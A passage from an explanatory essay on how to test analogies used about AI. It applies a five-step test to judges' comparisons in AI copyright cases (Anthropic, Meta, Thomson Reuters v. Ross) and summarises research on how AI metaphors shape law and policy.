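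1. Name the one claim that the comparison carries over to AI, as a full sentence. If there are two, such as that an AI could take control and that it would harm people, test them separately.
2. Name what caused this result in the source.
3. Check whether that cause is present in AI, using evidence about AI.
4. State the largest disanalogy, and say whether it weakens this particular claim.
5. Try a rival source, preferably one that an opponent would choose, and see whether the claim survives.

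People most often skip the second step. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of an argument that governments should regulate AI like cigarettes because both might do more harm than good. But governments restricted cigarettes after researchers had gathered a great deal of evidence that smoking kills people, not because cigarettes might be harmful. Someone who wants rules for AI before there is similar evidence would do better to compare it to new medicines, which companies must show are safe before selling them.

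The test also works on reassuring comparisons. A group of authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books, and argued that a flood of AI-written books would hurt their sales. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes him comparing the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". The comparison to test is his answer to the argument about sales. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* quotes him as writing that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works".

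The claim is that an AI trained on authors' books does no harm that copyright law should count when it produces competing books. This is different from saying that AI learns as children do, or that authors will lose no money.

**The cause in the source case.** There are two possible reasons why authors can't object to schoolchildren's writing lessons. One is that copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the ideas or the general style, so anyone may learn from a book and then write a different one. The other is that schoolchildren are very weak competition, because few ever publish a book and those who do take years.

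**Is the cause present in AI?** The reason about expression applies to AI as long as its books don't copy the originals, but the reason about weak competition doesn't, because one person with a language model can produce more books in a week than a school's former pupils will write in their lifetimes.

**The largest disanalogy** is scale, which matters if the law tolerates competition from pupils partly because there is so little of it. Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, called the analogy inapt for this reason when he decided a similar case against Meta that week. He thought the real danger was "market dilution", in which AI produces so many competing works that authors can no longer sell theirs.

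**A rival source.** A publisher that paid ten thousand people to study bestsellers and write similar but original novels would match the scale of AI better than a classroom does. Authors might be ruined, but copyright would probably not help them, because nobody would have copied their books. This comparison therefore partly supports Alsup's legal claim, but not the comforting picture of a classroom. However, the hired writers could read the books without copying them, whereas Anthropic had to copy them to train on them. A court still has to decide whether to excuse that copying, and it may consider the harm to authors when it does.

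The comparison therefore gives good support to the claim that learning from a book is not wrong in itself, but very little to the claim that authors face only ordinary competition. Although the judges' disagreement about schoolchildren affected their reasoning, both ruled for the AI company on training in these cases. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria considered market dilution highly relevant, but the authors suing Meta had not made a sufficient case for it.

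### How comparisons enter law and policy

Matthijs Maas reviewed 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. They include animals, aliens, gods and "mind children", and each directs officials to different questions. Officials who compare AI to an animal ask who is liable for what it does and whether anyone may mistreat it, while those who compare it to our child ask what its makers owe it. Comparing AI to a god or a demon implies that it is beyond human control and that regulators can do little about it.

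Maas describes five stages at which such comparisons have an effect. They influence which inventions attract money and talent, which scholars study the results, which problems reach politicians, which solutions officials consider, and how courts apply existing law.

In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists rejected the comparison between humans and machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with, while the United States later spent a billion dollars on a programme to build "machines that think". The American military called the internet "cyberspace" and described it as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, which Maas thinks helped bring about US Cyber Command. But the military may have wanted a larger role before it adopted the word, and that would have given it good reason to like the word.

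A choice of word can also settle a question that nobody has discussed. Officials who call AI a "product" will tend to use product safety law, which does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, quotes a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. Guardrails make sense only if we have decided to stay on the path, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, asked whether we shouldn't move to a different one.

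Maas suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor brings out, which it hides, what other metaphors were available, and what each would mean for regulation, including which agency would be in charge. These questions usefully add to the five-step test, which doesn't cover who gains from a comparison. Maas also holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems fair for a label such as "frontier model", but an inference can be wrong, such as concluding from a comparison with gorillas that people will lose control of AI.

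Analogies are especially likely to influence courts, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them to old ones. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under international law. In the United States, a company whose chatbot defames someone might escape liability if a court treats the chatbot as a search engine, but probably not if the court treats it as the author of what it writes.

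### The judge and the sculptor

In one lawsuit over AI, a judge said that an analogy changed his mind. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. The start-up Ross Intelligence trained an AI search tool on about 25,000 memos that contractors had prepared using those headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement.

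Ross argued that a headnote, or summary, that stays close to the text of a court decision isn't original enough for copyright, because nobody owns that text. In 2023 the judge, Stephanos Bibas, left this question to a jury because he thought the answer depended on how much the headnotes overlapped with the decisions. He reversed himself in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), where he compared the editor to a sculptor. Nobody can own the copyright in a block of marble, but a sculptor makes an original work by choosing what to cut away, and Bibas reasoned that an editor does the same with a long decision. He ruled that the headnotes were original, and that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them unless their copyright had expired.

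Bibas's ruling rested only partly on the sculptor analogy. He gave a separate reason for finding the headnotes original as a collection, and he rejected Ross's fair use defence on other grounds. He also did not rule for Thomson Reuters on headnotes that copied a court decision word for word, where the analogy mattered most.

The comparison can be challenged at the second step of the test. A sculptor's choices are original partly because the same block could become a horse or a saint, whereas an editor is supposed to report what the court held. A student who highlights the key sentences of a textbook also chooses what to keep, but few people would call the result a new work. Ross attacked the analogy on appeal, arguing in a brief quoted by Law360 that the sculptor "undermines, rather than supports" the decision.

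Ross lost the appeal on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that the appeal court found the headnotes original because editors use judgment in choosing which principles to summarise and how to word them. That reasoning doesn't depend on comparing an editor to a sculptor, so the result may well have been right whether or not the comparison is a good one.

This was the first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training, but Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out that Ross's tool only found existing passages and did not write new text. The court left open whether a company may use other people's books to train a model that does write new text. Lawyers in cases about such models can still argue over whether the model is more like a schoolchild or a factory.
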